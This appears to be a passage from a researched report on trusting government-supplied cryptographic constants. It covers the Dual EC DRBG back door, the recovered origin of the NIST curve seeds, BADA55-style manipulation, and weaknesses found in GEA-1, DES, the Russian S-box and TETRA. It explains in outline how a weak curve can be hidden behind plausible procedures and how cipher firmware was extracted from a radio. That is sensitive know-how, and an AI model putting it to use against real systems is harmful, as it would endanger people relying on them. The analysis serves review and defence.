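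Certicom apparently did not report any of this to ANSI. Brown said years later that he had tried to make the possibility known "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. He said he had expected the eventual publicity to make the proposers withdraw the default points. The company also had a commercial interest. It later obtained patents on ways of avoiding the back door, and its European patent covers exploiting it as well.

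The American patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense in spring 2005 to ask whether it should be kept secret. The department replied in February 2006 that it need not be, and the NSA gave the same answer about the full application in April 2007. Bernstein and colleagues infer that the NSA knew of the back door by April 2005. The NSA's willingness to let the application be published is weak evidence that it had nothing to hide, because a secrecy order would have told two experts on the committee that they had found something important. The World Intellectual Property Organization published the application in July 2006, but almost no one read it until December 2013.

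The other warning did reach the committee. According to Kelsey, Ferguson described the attack to the ANSI group in 2005, two years before he and Shumow presented it in public. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted devices already using those points to qualify for government certification, and that it would be reasonable for the standard to let other users generate their own.

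The first part of that answer is irrelevant, because a classified procedure protects the points from everyone except the agency that runs it. Kelsey recalled that the threat "didn't seem like a real threat" to the group. The obvious step was to generate new, verifiably random points by hashing a published seed, so that anyone could repeat the computation. The group did not do this because at least one vendor had already built products with the original points.

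### The appendix and the certification rule

When NIST turned the ANSI text into its own standard, SP 800-90, it added an appendix, as a compromise, that explained how users could generate verifiably random points. Anyone who distrusted the NSA's constants could apparently replace them with points of their own.

Two other passages made the appendix nearly useless. In one, NIST advised readers to keep the listed points, "to avoid using potentially weak points" of their own. The other required the listed points in any product seeking certification under FIPS 140-2, the programme through which laboratories test cryptographic products for federal use. A company that used the appendix to generate its own points would have had to give up certification and most of its government customers.

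OpenSSL's developers knew about the possible back door and wanted to use their own points, but learned that under this rule they needed the NSA's to obtain the certificate. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used the procedure in the appendix. Juniper did replace Q, but it had certified its devices with another generator.

The certification rule may have been an oversight. It was already in the ANSI draft of June 2004, which predates the appendix, and whoever added the appendix may not have thought to change the rule. SP 800-90 also did not explain what power a person gained by choosing the points, so a reader who found the appendix would have seen no strong reason to use it.

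### The bias papers, 2006

NIST published a draft of SP 800-90 on 16 December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was biased, so that some values came up more often than others. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, of Eindhoven University of Technology, improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

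The bias arises because the generator drops so few bits. As the previous section explained, about 32,768 candidates fit each 240-bit output. The count typically varies by about 128 from output to output, so an output can easily be 0.4 per cent more or less likely than average. In general, dropping t bits leaves a typical variation of about 2^(−t/2). With 128 dropped bits, the variation would have been about 2^−64, which nobody could detect.

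Dropping that many bits would also have closed the back door. So NIST could have closed it in 2006, even without believing it existed, by fixing a statistical defect that two papers had documented.

Gjøsteen thought the bias had a modest practical effect but was unacceptable in a generator whose whole appeal was its mathematical basis. He also missed the deadline, but NIST was not strict about deadlines. It acted on one comment that arrived two days late, considered another from Johnson at the end of March, and was still editing the text in May. It published the standard in June with the full bias.

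Felten reports that the NSA said the bias needed no repair, and that NIST accepted this. He regards the bias as one of two red flags, either of which should have been enough to remove the generator. Kelsey, writing from inside NIST, makes the same judgement in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), where he says the bias was slight but violated the institute's own requirements. The NSA's advice was defensible as far as the bias went, but NIST could not tell whether the agency was honestly describing a small flaw or protecting a large one. NIST did not need to know, because dropping more bits to reduce the bias would only have slowed a generator that was already too slow for most purposes.

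### Shumow and Ferguson's talk, 2007

NIST's March 2007 revision changed when the generator updates its state but kept the same points and number of dropped bits. That August, Shumow and Ferguson gave a short, informal talk on the "possibility of a back door" at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They did not claim that anyone had the trapdoor value.

The wider public heard about it in November from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier (2007) told readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. He also warned that, even if nobody knew d, solving the discrete logarithm once for the standard's points would break every product that used them.

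Schneier doubted that the back door was deliberate, however, because it seemed a poor one. It was public and "rather obvious", and the generator was so slow that nobody would choose it. This argument is sensible for users who compare four generators and pick the best, but it does not apply to the users who turned out to matter, who took whatever generator their software library gave them.

NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, so it was not withdrawing the algorithm. Analyzing the published standard could not have produced such evidence. Someone who holds d can prove it by revealing the number, since anyone can check that P = dQ, but has every reason to keep a working back door secret. NIST's demand for evidence therefore put the burden of proof on outsiders, who could not show that anyone held d without solving the discrete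 logarithm problem or stealing documents.

Academic cryptographers made a different mistake. Bernstein and colleagues write that their community considered Dual EC "dead and gone" by the end of 2007. Yet NIST's public list of certified products eventually showed Dual EC in more than 50 cryptographic modules. Inclusion in a module does not mean that customers used the generator, but anyone who checked the list would have seen that companies were still building it in.

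### The contract with RSA

The most important of these products was RSA's BSAFE library. RSA made Dual EC the library's default generator in 2004, before NIST had published a draft. In December 2013 Reuters reported that this choice was part of a contract for which the NSA paid RSA $10 million.

RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into its products, but it did not deny receiving the money. It said it had never hidden its relationship with the NSA and had trusted the agency's guidance. The denial may well be accurate as worded. In 2004 nobody had published the bias or the back door, so a company could have accepted the payment without knowing that anything was wrong. It is harder to explain why RSA kept the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Its chairman later said that the company had stopped leading research on encryption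 and relied on standards bodies such as NIST.

The deal also affected the review. According to Reuters, the NSA cited RSA's early adoption when it argued for Dual EC at NIST, and RSA later cited NIST's approval to explain why it used the generator. NIST and RSA each took the other's acceptance as independent support, although the NSA had influenced both. In 2005, the NSA also gave existing use as its reason for keeping its own points. A contributor that can pay for early adoption can create a compatibility problem and later cite it to reviewers as a reason not to change the design.

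### Press reports and withdrawal, 2013 to 2015

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. The reports described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and the *Times* linked it to the generator that two Microsoft cryptographers had criticised in 2007.

NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual EC within days and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from the draft in April 2014 and from the final text in June 2015. By December 2013, according to Kelsey, many vendors had "scrambled to remove or disable it". The main argument for leaving Dual EC alone had been that existing products would be hard to change. The vendors' quick response suggests that NIST and the ANSI group had greatly overestimated that difficulty.

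Ron Rivest, a cryptographer who also advised the committee, thought that few people had used the generator and that the direct damage might be small. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* quotes him as calling the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable", because other standards it had developed with the NSA now needed critical review. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, add that the disclosures made some governments and companies want even more to write their own cryptographic standards.

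### Evidence that the NSA intended a back door

The most direct evidence is second-hand. The *Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and that the agency had privately called its campaign at ISO "a challenge in finesse". The newspapers have never published those memos, so outsiders cannot tell whether the memos mention the points P and Q, or how much the reporters had to infer. The *Times* also reported that the NSA had eventually become the standard's sole editor, but NIST's records list Kelsey and his colleague Elaine Barker as authors. This may be because the memos referred to the ISO version.

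According to a leaked description, the NSA's "SIGINT Enabling" programme aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for commercial public key technologies. This establishes that the agency had such a policy, but the passages Felten quotes do not name Dual EC.

The agency's conduct considerably strengthens the case that the flaw was deliberate. It rejected a public procedure for choosing Q, told Johnson not to talk about it, argued against dropping more bits from the output, and reportedly paid RSA to use a slow and unattractive generator. Each of these actions could have an innocent explanation, such as habitual secrecy or a wish to protect equipment already in service, but an intent to keep a backdoor would explain them all.

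Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive arm from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use. He had told the standards writers that nobody else would choose it because it was ugly and slow, and that they could let other people use any parameters as long as the NSA's stayed in the standard.

Other evidence supports some of George's account. NIST told its advisers that the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm, and the NSA had told the ANSI group that other users might reasonably generate their own points. But if the NSA had expected to be the only user, it would have had little reason to replace an international draft or to pay a company to make the generator its default. The certification rule also denied other users the freedom George described. The NSA's own use of Dual EC is weak evidence for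 his account, because an exclusive back door would not have exposed the agency to anyone else as long as it kept d secret. George may have accurately described what his directorate wanted while another part of the agency had other plans.

In January 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, said it was "regrettable" that the agency had not dropped its support for Dual EC after researchers found the potential back door. He did not say whether the agency had designed the algorithm to have one. Bernstein and colleagues found no public comment from the NSA on the certification rule, the instruction to Johnson, the payment to RSA or the leaked description of its work on standards.

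The experts who examined NIST's records disagreed about intent. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door. Lipner, who attended the same briefings, saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt by NIST or the NSA to undermine the algorithm. They differed partly because Lipner was commenting on the history that NIST presented, while Felten also took account of the leaked programme. Felten's conclusion is better supported, but it remains an inference because nobody outside the NSA is known to have seen d or any record of how the agency made Q.

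### Failures of expertise, procedure and will

NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on its staff when it wrote the standard. Its staff worked mainly on the generators they understood and left Dual EC to the NSA, which had far stronger specialists. They had some reason to trust the agency, because its unexplained changes to an earlier cipher had turned out to improve it. A specialist would probably have seen the attack in 2004, when Kelsey was asking about Q. The lack of expertise explains much less after Ferguson's report in 2005, because NIST then knew what the attack was, who had supplied the points and how to make safer ones, and it didn't need advanced mathematics to act on that knowledge.

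Poor procedure made the warnings easier to dismiss. The ANSI drafts were not public, and SP 800-90 mentioned NSA contributors only in its acknowledgements. Lipner found that NIST had carried over parts of the ANSI text without fully reviewing them, and kept no clear record of which objections it considered or why it rejected them. Kelsey adds that the editors ignored or played down comments from outsiders, and that Dual EC had a champion on the committee. Felten says a committee that works by compromise will often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and that seems harmless to the others. This may be tolerable for an industry standard, but NIST was supposed to exercise its own judgement.

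Better records would not have changed NIST's decisions to keep the generator in 2005, 2006 and 2007. It knew of a serious objection each time, but kept the generator because its staff thought a back door unlikely and removal would inconvenience people who already used the points. The law required NIST to consult the NSA but did not require it to obey. A 1989 agreement allowed the NSA to take disputes to higher levels of government and delay a standard in the meantime, which may have discouraged resistance, but Lipner saw no sign that NIST had tested its authority over Dual EC.

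One NIST employee told the advisers that the institute had asked whether it thought there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The answer to the first question depended on the NSA's intentions, and NIST changed its answer only when newspapers reported on them. NIST could have answered the second question in 2005. The draft included three other generators, all faster, and a public ceremony to choose new points would have taken very little time.

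## Judging constants whose origin is unexplained

The NSA also supplied the constants for a family of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and that are still widely used. The most important of these curves is P-256, which is used in the best-studied version of Dual EC. Until October 2026, nobody could explain where the constants came from, and cryptographers disagreed about how much this mattered. The explanation they now have looks innocent, so a reviewer can compare what people feared with what probably happened.

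### Curves made from a published seed

P-256 is the set of points that satisfy y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a 256-bit prime. The designers used −3 because it speeds up the arithmetic, which leaves b as the only coefficient without an obvious source. It has 77 digits and begins 41058363. The NSA derived it with a procedure from an ANSI standard called X9.62, which works roughly like this:

1. Pick a seed of 160 bits.
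2. Apply the hash function SHA-1 to the seed, and to a value derived from it, to get a number c of about 256 bits.
3. Find a b for which b²c = −27 modulo the prime (−27 is the cube of −3). About half the values of c have no solution, and then the designer starts again with a new seed.
4. Count the points on the curve. If the count is not prime, or the curve has one of a few known weaknesses, start again.

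The number of points on the curve has to be prime because an attacker could otherwise split the discrete logarithm problem into smaller problems and solve them separately. Most seeds fail this test. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda estimates in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that about one seed in 256 gives a usable curve of this size.

NIST published the seeds with the curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the seed for P-256 as C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90 in hexadecimal. Because the seed is public, b counts as verifiably random, but that term overstates what the procedure guarantees. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the SHA-1 hash, so a designer can't start with a particular b and work back to a seed, but they can still try a great many seeds and publish the one that gives the most convenient curve.

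Hashing would have protected Dual EC's Q much better than it protects the choice of a curve, because trying more seeds does not help a designer learn d. A designer might be able to test curves for a weakness, and trying more seeds would then make it easier to find a weak one.

### How far a search can reach

Suppose the NSA knew of a secret attack that worked on one curve in 2^k. If it examined N usable curves, the chance of finding at least one weak curve would be 1 − (1 − 2^−k)^N. This is about 63 per cent when N = 2^k and 95 per cent when N = 3 × 2^k.

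With k = 20, the agency would have to examine about a million usable curves. At one usable curve per 256 seeds, it would have to try 2^28 seeds, or about 268 million. If a processor took one second per seed, mostly spent counting points on the curve, a thousand processors would finish in about three days.

With k = 40, it would need about a trillion usable curves and 2^48 seeds. The same thousand processors would take almost 9,000 years, and a million would take about nine. In 1997, when the NSA made the seeds, counting points took far longer than it does now.

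These times assume that the agency had to count the points on every curve. If it could recognise a weak curve quickly from b alone, it could discard nearly all the seeds before counting any points. At a billion quick tests a second, checking 2^48 seeds would take a little over three days. Outsiders cannot say which values of k were feasible, because the speed of the test depends on a secret attack they don't know.

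### The dispute over the NIST curves

Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, two of the cryptographers who documented the Dual EC affair, were among the most prominent critics of the NIST curves. On their website SafeCurves, they rate curves partly by how much room the designer had to manipulate them, and they classed P-256 as "manipulatable" because of its unexplained seed. In a talk, Chuengsatiansup, Hülsing and colleagues (2014), a group that included Lange, similarly objected that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had chosen the curves and that the hash function also came from the NSA. They added that P-224, a smaller curve in the family, is not "twist-secure", meaning that careless software can leak a key if an attacker sends it a point from a related curve.

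The seed was only one of the agency's choices. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) lists others, including the primes, the way software transmits points, and ECDSA, the signature method that uses the curves. A reviewer satisfied about the seed would still have to consider all of these.

The critics claimed that nobody outside the NSA could rule out a weakness in P-256, not that they had found one. They were correct, but we can infer little from this about how likely a weakness is.

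In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes argued, in Valsorda's summary, that even with full control over the seed the NSA would have needed a class of weak curves so large that other researchers would probably have found it. There are about 2^256 possible values of b, so a weakness with k = 40 would affect about 2^216 of them, and one with k = 20 about 2^236.

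The known weak classes are much rarer. For example, a curve is easy to break if its number of points equals the prime, but only about one random curve in 2^128 has this property. No search through seeds would find one, and the standard excludes them anyway. Several mathematicians discovered this attack independently in the late 1990s, around the time the NSA was making its curves. New weak classes do turn up, then, but the independent discoveries suggest that an agency could not count on being the only one to find them.

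The argument from Koblitz and Menezes gets stronger with time. By 2026, cryptographers had studied the NIST curves for more than 25 years, with large rewards for anyone who broke them. Someone deciding whether to adopt the curves in 2000 had much less evidence, because elliptic curve cryptography was only 15 years old. A reviewer of a new contribution usually has similarly little evidence, and cannot give the absence of known attacks the weight it would have after decades of research.

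Valsorda also argues that the agency would have had little motive to plant a weak curve, because it would not be an exclusive back door. The seeds are inputs to a hash and, unlike Dual EC's points, have no trapdoor value. Anyone who discovered the same mathematics could exploit the curve, including against the US government, whose approved list for national security systems contains NIST curves. The argument is weaker if the agency was confident of staying decades ahead of its rivals, since it might then have accepted the risk.

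He also finds Dual EC reassuring, because such a conspicuous back door suggests that the NSA is bad at making them. That inference is weaker, since outsiders only know about the back doors that somebody noticed.

### The origin of the seeds

For years the only account of where the seeds came from was a recollection. Solinas told colleagues that he had hashed a joking sentence, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and had lost the exact wording along with an old computer. He later tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. Solinas died in 2023. That year Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the inputs behind the five main seeds, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. He hoped that people who crack passwords would guess the sentences.

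The recollection was wrong. In October 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic claimed the bounty after one of the company's internal Claude models found the answer in under half an hour. The NSA's program had generated the seeds with lrand48, an ordinary random-number function in the C programming language, using the computer's clock as the starting value. The function is far too predictable for making secret keys, but that doesn't matter for seeds that will be made public.

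Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes the model's method. The model wrote a program that compared the published seeds with 34 combinations of generators typical of the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is characteristic of lrand48 and had a one in 5,810 chance of happening by accident. The seeds for P-256 and its relatives preserve fewer bits of each output, so the model used a mathematical technique called lattice reduction to recover the generator's internal state. It then ran the generator backwards to find its starting number. The ten starting numbers it recovered all corresponded to times between May 1997 and April 1998.

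The dates are good evidence, but the exact match is stronger. A run of lrand48 has about 2^32 possible starting numbers. If the published seed can be any of the first 8,000 or so candidates in a run, there are about 2^45 possibilities. Since a seed has 160 bits, the chance that one of them would match a given seed by accident is about one in 2^115. The researchers published their code, and Valsorda reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he wrote his own version and got the same seeds. The result therefore doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in publicising its model.

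The P-256 seed comes from a program run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tested each group as a seed. The 1,842nd candidate became the seed for P-256.

The published P-256 seed was not the first valid candidate in its run. Valsorda's list shows that candidate 876 also gives a valid curve, which the NSA never published. This contradicts news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, which reports that the agency published the first valid candidate in each run. Across the six runs for curves of this type, Valsorda found 21 valid seeds, of which the agency published ten. His count already allows for one undocumented rule, which rejects a curve if its number of points has more bits than the prime. He could not find a rule that explains the remaining omissions, and suspects that a bug may have made a test give the wrong answer half the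 time.

Valsorda makes a generous estimate of how much choice this left the NSA. He assumes the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 valid candidates that followed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or about 2^26, and 16 is 2^4, so the agency would have had about 2^30 curves to choose from, which he calls "barely 30 bits of freedom". In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a technique for targeting a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits.

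Thirty bits would also have been too few for a weakness with k = 40, because the chance that 2^30 curves include a weak one is only about one in a thousand. But with k = 20, they would include about a thousand weak curves. The discovery therefore does not exclude a common weakness, and the case against one still depends on the argument from Koblitz and Menezes. That argument is strongest for common weaknesses, since a class that includes one curve in a million is the kind that other mathematicians are most likely to have found.

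Nobody has explained the seed of one little-used curve, B-163, or the base points of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, and news.at notes that there is no record of how often the NSA ran its program. The base points matter little for ordinary encryption, because none is much weaker than the rest. An attacker who could solve discrete logarithms for one base point G could solve them for any other base point H by finding the logarithms of both H and the target relative to G, then dividing the target's logarithm by H's.

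An innocent constant can still cause harm if nobody records where it came from. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that doubt about the seeds eroded trust in systems that secure much of the web. The NSA could have prevented this in 1997 by saving a short program and a list of start times.

### Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers and Brainpool

Designers who want to avoid such doubts often take their constants from an obvious source. The cipher Blowfish uses the digits of pi, and the NSA itself used the square roots of the first eight prime numbers in its SHA-2 hash functions. Such constants are called nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, after the magician's gesture of showing an empty sleeve. They reassure people only if the choice is simple. Digits of pi starting at the 4,817,202nd place would look suspicious, because the designer could have tried millions of other starting places.

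Brainpool, a German working group with members from industry and government, applied this idea to elliptic curves in 2005. It objected that NIST had not justified its seeds, so it derived its own from the digits of pi and of e, the base of natural logarithms, and published the procedure. Seeds derived this way are better than unexplained ones because the designer can no longer keep trying seeds until one produces the curve they want.

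But somebody still has to decide how to turn pi and e into a curve. A group including Chuengsatiansup, Hülsing and Bernstein made fun of such procedures with a set of curves called BADA55, after a string of hexadecimal digits that reads as "badass". Their talk introduced verifiable randomness as a way to make numbers with a secure hash "so that nobody has to trust us". They then tried seeds until they found curves that met this standard and had coefficients beginning BADA55EC.

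Another of their curves is more troubling because it has no unexplained seed. The group presented it as an improvement on Brainpool, with the newer SHA3-512 in place of SHA-1 and stricter security tests. They used the cosine of 1 as the seed, on the grounds that Brainpool had already used pi and e, and that an older hash function, MD5, had used sines. Each decision sounds reasonable, yet one coefficient of the 224-bit curve contains the string BADA55.

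The group did this by working backwards. It listed choices that a designer could plausibly defend and combined them into more than a million different procedures. It then used a computer to find one that gave the desired result, and wrote the justification afterwards. A given string of six hexadecimal digits appears somewhere in a random 224-bit number about once in 330,000 tries, so a million procedures were enough. The string stood in for a secret weakness with k of about 18.

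A designer can easily find about a million procedures for generating a constant. The starting value can be any of at least 17 familiar numbers, such as pi, e, the golden ratio, several square roots and the sines and cosines of small numbers. Pairing each of these with each of seven common hash functions gives 119 combinations. The designer also has to make many small decisions, such as whether a counter goes before or after the starting value and whether it has 16 or 32 bits. Thirteen such decisions with two options each multiply the total by 8,192, giving 974,848 procedures.

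The group estimated that an attacker could hide a one-in-a-million weakness behind standards like Brainpool's. For curves that Microsoft had proposed, which involved fewer arbitrary steps, the estimate was one in a hundred thousand. A reviewer who sees only the finished procedure therefore cannot tell whether its author chose it before or after looking at the results. The estimates do not mean that Brainpool or Microsoft hid a weakness.

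The same objection applies to the estimate of 30 bits for P-256, which assumes that the NSA had settled on lrand48 before it looked at any curves. If the NSA could have used any of the 34 combinations that Claude tried, the estimate would be about five bits higher, and the chance of finding a weakness with k = 40 would rise from about 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent, which is still low.

In Brainpool's main 256-bit curve, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of one coefficient are also the first 24 digits of the other. Two independent random numbers would almost never overlap like this. The procedure apparently used some of the same hash output for both coefficients, and nobody has found that this weakens the curve. A reviewer who knew only the coefficients might have taken the overlap for sabotage, but because the procedure is published, anyone can trace the overlap to a clumsy step.

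### Curve25519 and the limits of rigidity

Bernstein avoided random-looking constants when he designed Curve25519 in 2005. He set requirements for speed and security and chose the simplest curve that met them. Its equation is y² = x³ + 486662x² + x, modulo the prime 2^255 − 19. He chose a prime close to a power of two because this makes the arithmetic fast. The number 486662 comes from a search that started with the smallest candidates and worked upwards through more than 120,000 of them. Such a search gives the designer little freedom, because the rule fixes where it stops.

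Cryptographers use the term "rigidity" for how far a published procedure limits the designer's choices. SafeCurves rated Curve25519 "fully rigid" and Brainpool "somewhat rigid".

| Curve | Source of the main constant | Choices a sceptic can still question |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | lrand48, started from a clock reading in 1997 | The start time, the number of runs and the skipped candidate |
| Brainpool's 256-bit curve | A hash of digits of e | The constant, the hash function and the details of the procedure |
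| Curve25519 | An upward search from the smallest candidate | The requirements, the form of the equation and two rejected candidates |

Even Curve25519 involved some judgement. Two smaller values, 358990 and 464586, also passed the main tests. Bernstein rejected them because each leads to a prime slightly below 2^252, which would have raised the question of how software should handle certain secret keys. Others might have kept 358990 and dealt with the problem in software. But Bernstein named the values he rejected and gave a reason anyone can check, whereas nobody can say why the NSA passed over candidate 876.

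Valsorda considers rigidity overrated because reasonable designers disagree about what is best, and a clever one can find rational arguments for many different choices. The BADA55 curves support his argument. Rigidity is still useful for limiting the number of alternatives. An attacker with only ten defensible designs to choose from can exploit only a fairly common weakness, not the much rarer ones that a million designs would allow.

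Rigidity cannot exclude a weakness shared by all the designs that the requirements favour. If curves with small coefficients were weak for a reason only one agency knew, the agency would not have to search for a weak curve or make any strange choices. It could argue for simplicity and speed, and honest designers would agree. A random coefficient would protect better against this, because a random curve is unlikely to have any special structure, but then the reviewer has to ask where the randomness came from. P-256 has a random coefficient and Curve25519 a small one, so they have opposite strengths. However, P-256 also uses a special prime for speed, and its random coefficient does not protect it against a weakness in primes of that form.

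The origin of a design's constants is also only part of the case for it. Now that the seeds have an explanation, Valsorda says he would personally recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, mainly for practical reasons, including better formulas for adding points and software with machine-checked proofs that its arithmetic is correct.

### Questions to ask of any constant

Experience with these curves suggests four questions for a reviewer who receives a constant from another government, whether a curve coefficient or a number in a safety specification.

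- What is its source? The contributor should supply the program, its inputs and the date, preferably in a record made at the time. A sincere recollection isn't enough, since Solinas's own account of the seeds was wrong.
- Which alternatives did the contributor reject, and why? The reviewer should ask for every candidate that passed the stated tests, and treat one that disappeared without a reason as a sign of an unstated rule. The rule may be harmless, or just a bug, but the reviewer cannot assess it without knowing what it is.
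- How much freedom was left? The reviewer should multiply the options at each step, including the choice of procedure, and express the total as a power of two. With 2^f options and a weakness that affects one in 2^k, the chance that the contributor could have found a weak one is about 2^(f − k) when f is well below k, and close to certain when f is well above it. Nobody can calculate k for an unknown weakness, so the aim is to make f as small as possible.
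- Can the reviewer regenerate it? The reviewer should write new software from the description and check that it gives the same constant to the last digit. Success establishes that the description is complete, but not that the contributor chose the procedure before seeing the result. For that, the contributor has to publish the procedure before anyone can know some of its inputs, such as the numbers drawn in a future public lottery.

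## How outsiders have found weaknesses in government-backed ciphers

A reviewer who cannot find out where a design came from can still study the design. Outside cryptographers have done this with several ciphers that governments wrote or influenced, and have found deliberate weaknesses in some. Other odd features turned out to be harmless, and in one case they made the cipher stronger.

### GEA-1 and a million random variants

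GEA-1 encrypted mobile internet traffic on GPRS, the data service of second-generation phone networks. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in the late 1990s and kept the algorithm secret. Eight cryptographers, including Christof Beierle and Gregor Leander, released the first public analysis in 2021 after an anonymous source gave them the algorithm.

GEA-1 uses a 64-bit key to fill three shift registers, which are rows of 31, 32 and 33 bits that move along one place at each step. It combines their outputs into a keystream, a series of random-looking bits that it XORs with the data. The way GEA-1 loads the key allows only 2^40 starting combinations of the 31-bit and 33-bit registers, although one would expect close to 2^64 because they hold 64 bits between them.

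An attacker can use this to split up the search. They first list the 32-bit register's output for each of its 2^32 starting states. They then go through the 2^40 combinations for the other two registers, remove each combination's output from the observed keystream, and look up the remainder in the list. According to Amzaleg and Dinur's *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, the attack takes about 2^40 steps, 44 GiB of memory and only 65 bits of known keystream. Trying every key would take about 17 million times as many steps.

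To test whether this could have been an accident, Beierle's group generated variants of the cipher with randomly chosen registers and measured how much strength each one lost. XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored* quotes the group as saying that "in a million tries we never even got close to such a weak instance". If a random design had three chances in a million of being this weak, a million tries would have produced at least one 95 per cent of the time. Since none came close, the real chance is probably far smaller.

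ETSI admitted the weakness in GEA-1 and attributed it to the export rules of the time, which limited the strength of encryption. The group had concluded that the weakness was deliberate without any internal documents, so ETSI's admission is good evidence that the method works. The group also found a slower attack on the successor, GEA-2, but no comparable flaw. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI then decided that smartphones should stop supporting GEA-2 as well.

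### The DES tables

The same kind of comparison gave the opposite result for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. DES relies on eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables, and the NSA had advised on the design. Critics could tell that the tables were not random and suspected a hidden weakness.

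In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and tracks how the difference changes inside the cipher. If one of the cipher's tables turns one difference into another too often, the pattern reveals part of the key. The DES tables resisted this attack much better than random tables would have.

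In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir report that Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, told them his team had discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chosen the cipher's tables to defeat it. The team kept this secret for 18 years for national security reasons. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith calculates that the attack needs more than 10^15 bytes (about a million gigabytes) of text chosen by the attacker.

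A comparison with random designs can therefore show that somebody chose a feature deliberately, but not whether they meant to strengthen or weaken the cipher. The reviewer also has to know which attack the feature affects. Outsiders did not know this in 1977, so a table strengthened against differential cryptanalysis looked much like one with a planted flaw. DES's 56-bit key, whose length was public from the start, eventually made the cipher insecure.

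### The Russian table

Russia's hash function Streebog and its cipher Kuznyechik share a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The standards list the table's values but not their origin. According to *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, when cryptographers asked about this at conferences, the designers usually answered, in effect, that they had picked the table at random.

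The S-box, a lookup table shared by Streebog and Kuznyechik, was not random. Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2016), in *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and STRIBOBr1*, rebuilt it from a few much smaller components. A year later, Perrin and Udovenko found a different construction that gave the same table. Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, described a third, so simple that he believes it is the one the designers used.

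The third construction divides bytes into groups in two ways, one based on multiplication and the other on addition, in a special arithmetic that cryptographers use for bytes. The table sends each of 16 multiplication groups, which have 15 members each, into a different addition group of 16. The other 16 inputs go to the one remaining place in each addition group. Counting the possible tables shows that a random one would do this about once in 2^887. A coincidence of this size would be unlikely even after 2^100 attempts to find a pattern, although people who look long enough will find some pattern in any table.

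So the designers built the table on purpose and gave a misleading account of it, but their reasons are less clear. It is hard to see how a whole team could forget a construction this specific, although an inaccurate account can be an honest mistake, as it was with the seeds of the NIST curves. But nobody has published an attack that uses the structure, and designers sometimes have good reasons to want structure in a table. One of the designers of the Belarusian cipher BelT openly explained why his team had used a related construction, and Perrin saw nothing wrong with that choice.

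Perrin worries that the table might interact badly with another part of the cipher, in a way that only someone who knew the table's structure would notice. In February 2019 he told an internet research group on cryptography that both algorithms needed a fresh analysis (*Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*). In *New Results on the Russian S-box*, he advised against using them until the designers had given a satisfactory explanation. His position is reasonable, since he had caught the designers in a false statement but had not found a flaw.

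### TETRA and the cost of secrecy

Perrin could work from a published table, but Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, first had to extract the ciphers they wanted to study from a radio. The ciphers are part of TETRA, an ETSI standard for radios used by police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries. ETSI showed the ciphers only to approved parties who signed a non-disclosure agreement, and required manufacturers to protect them against reverse engineering.

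In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. They exploited a programming error in how the radio handled commands from an attached computer to run their own code on the radio's main processor. They then took over a second processor, where an encrypted module contained the ciphers. They worked out the module's key by repeatedly removing parts of a lookup table from the processor's fast memory and measuring how much longer decryption took each time.

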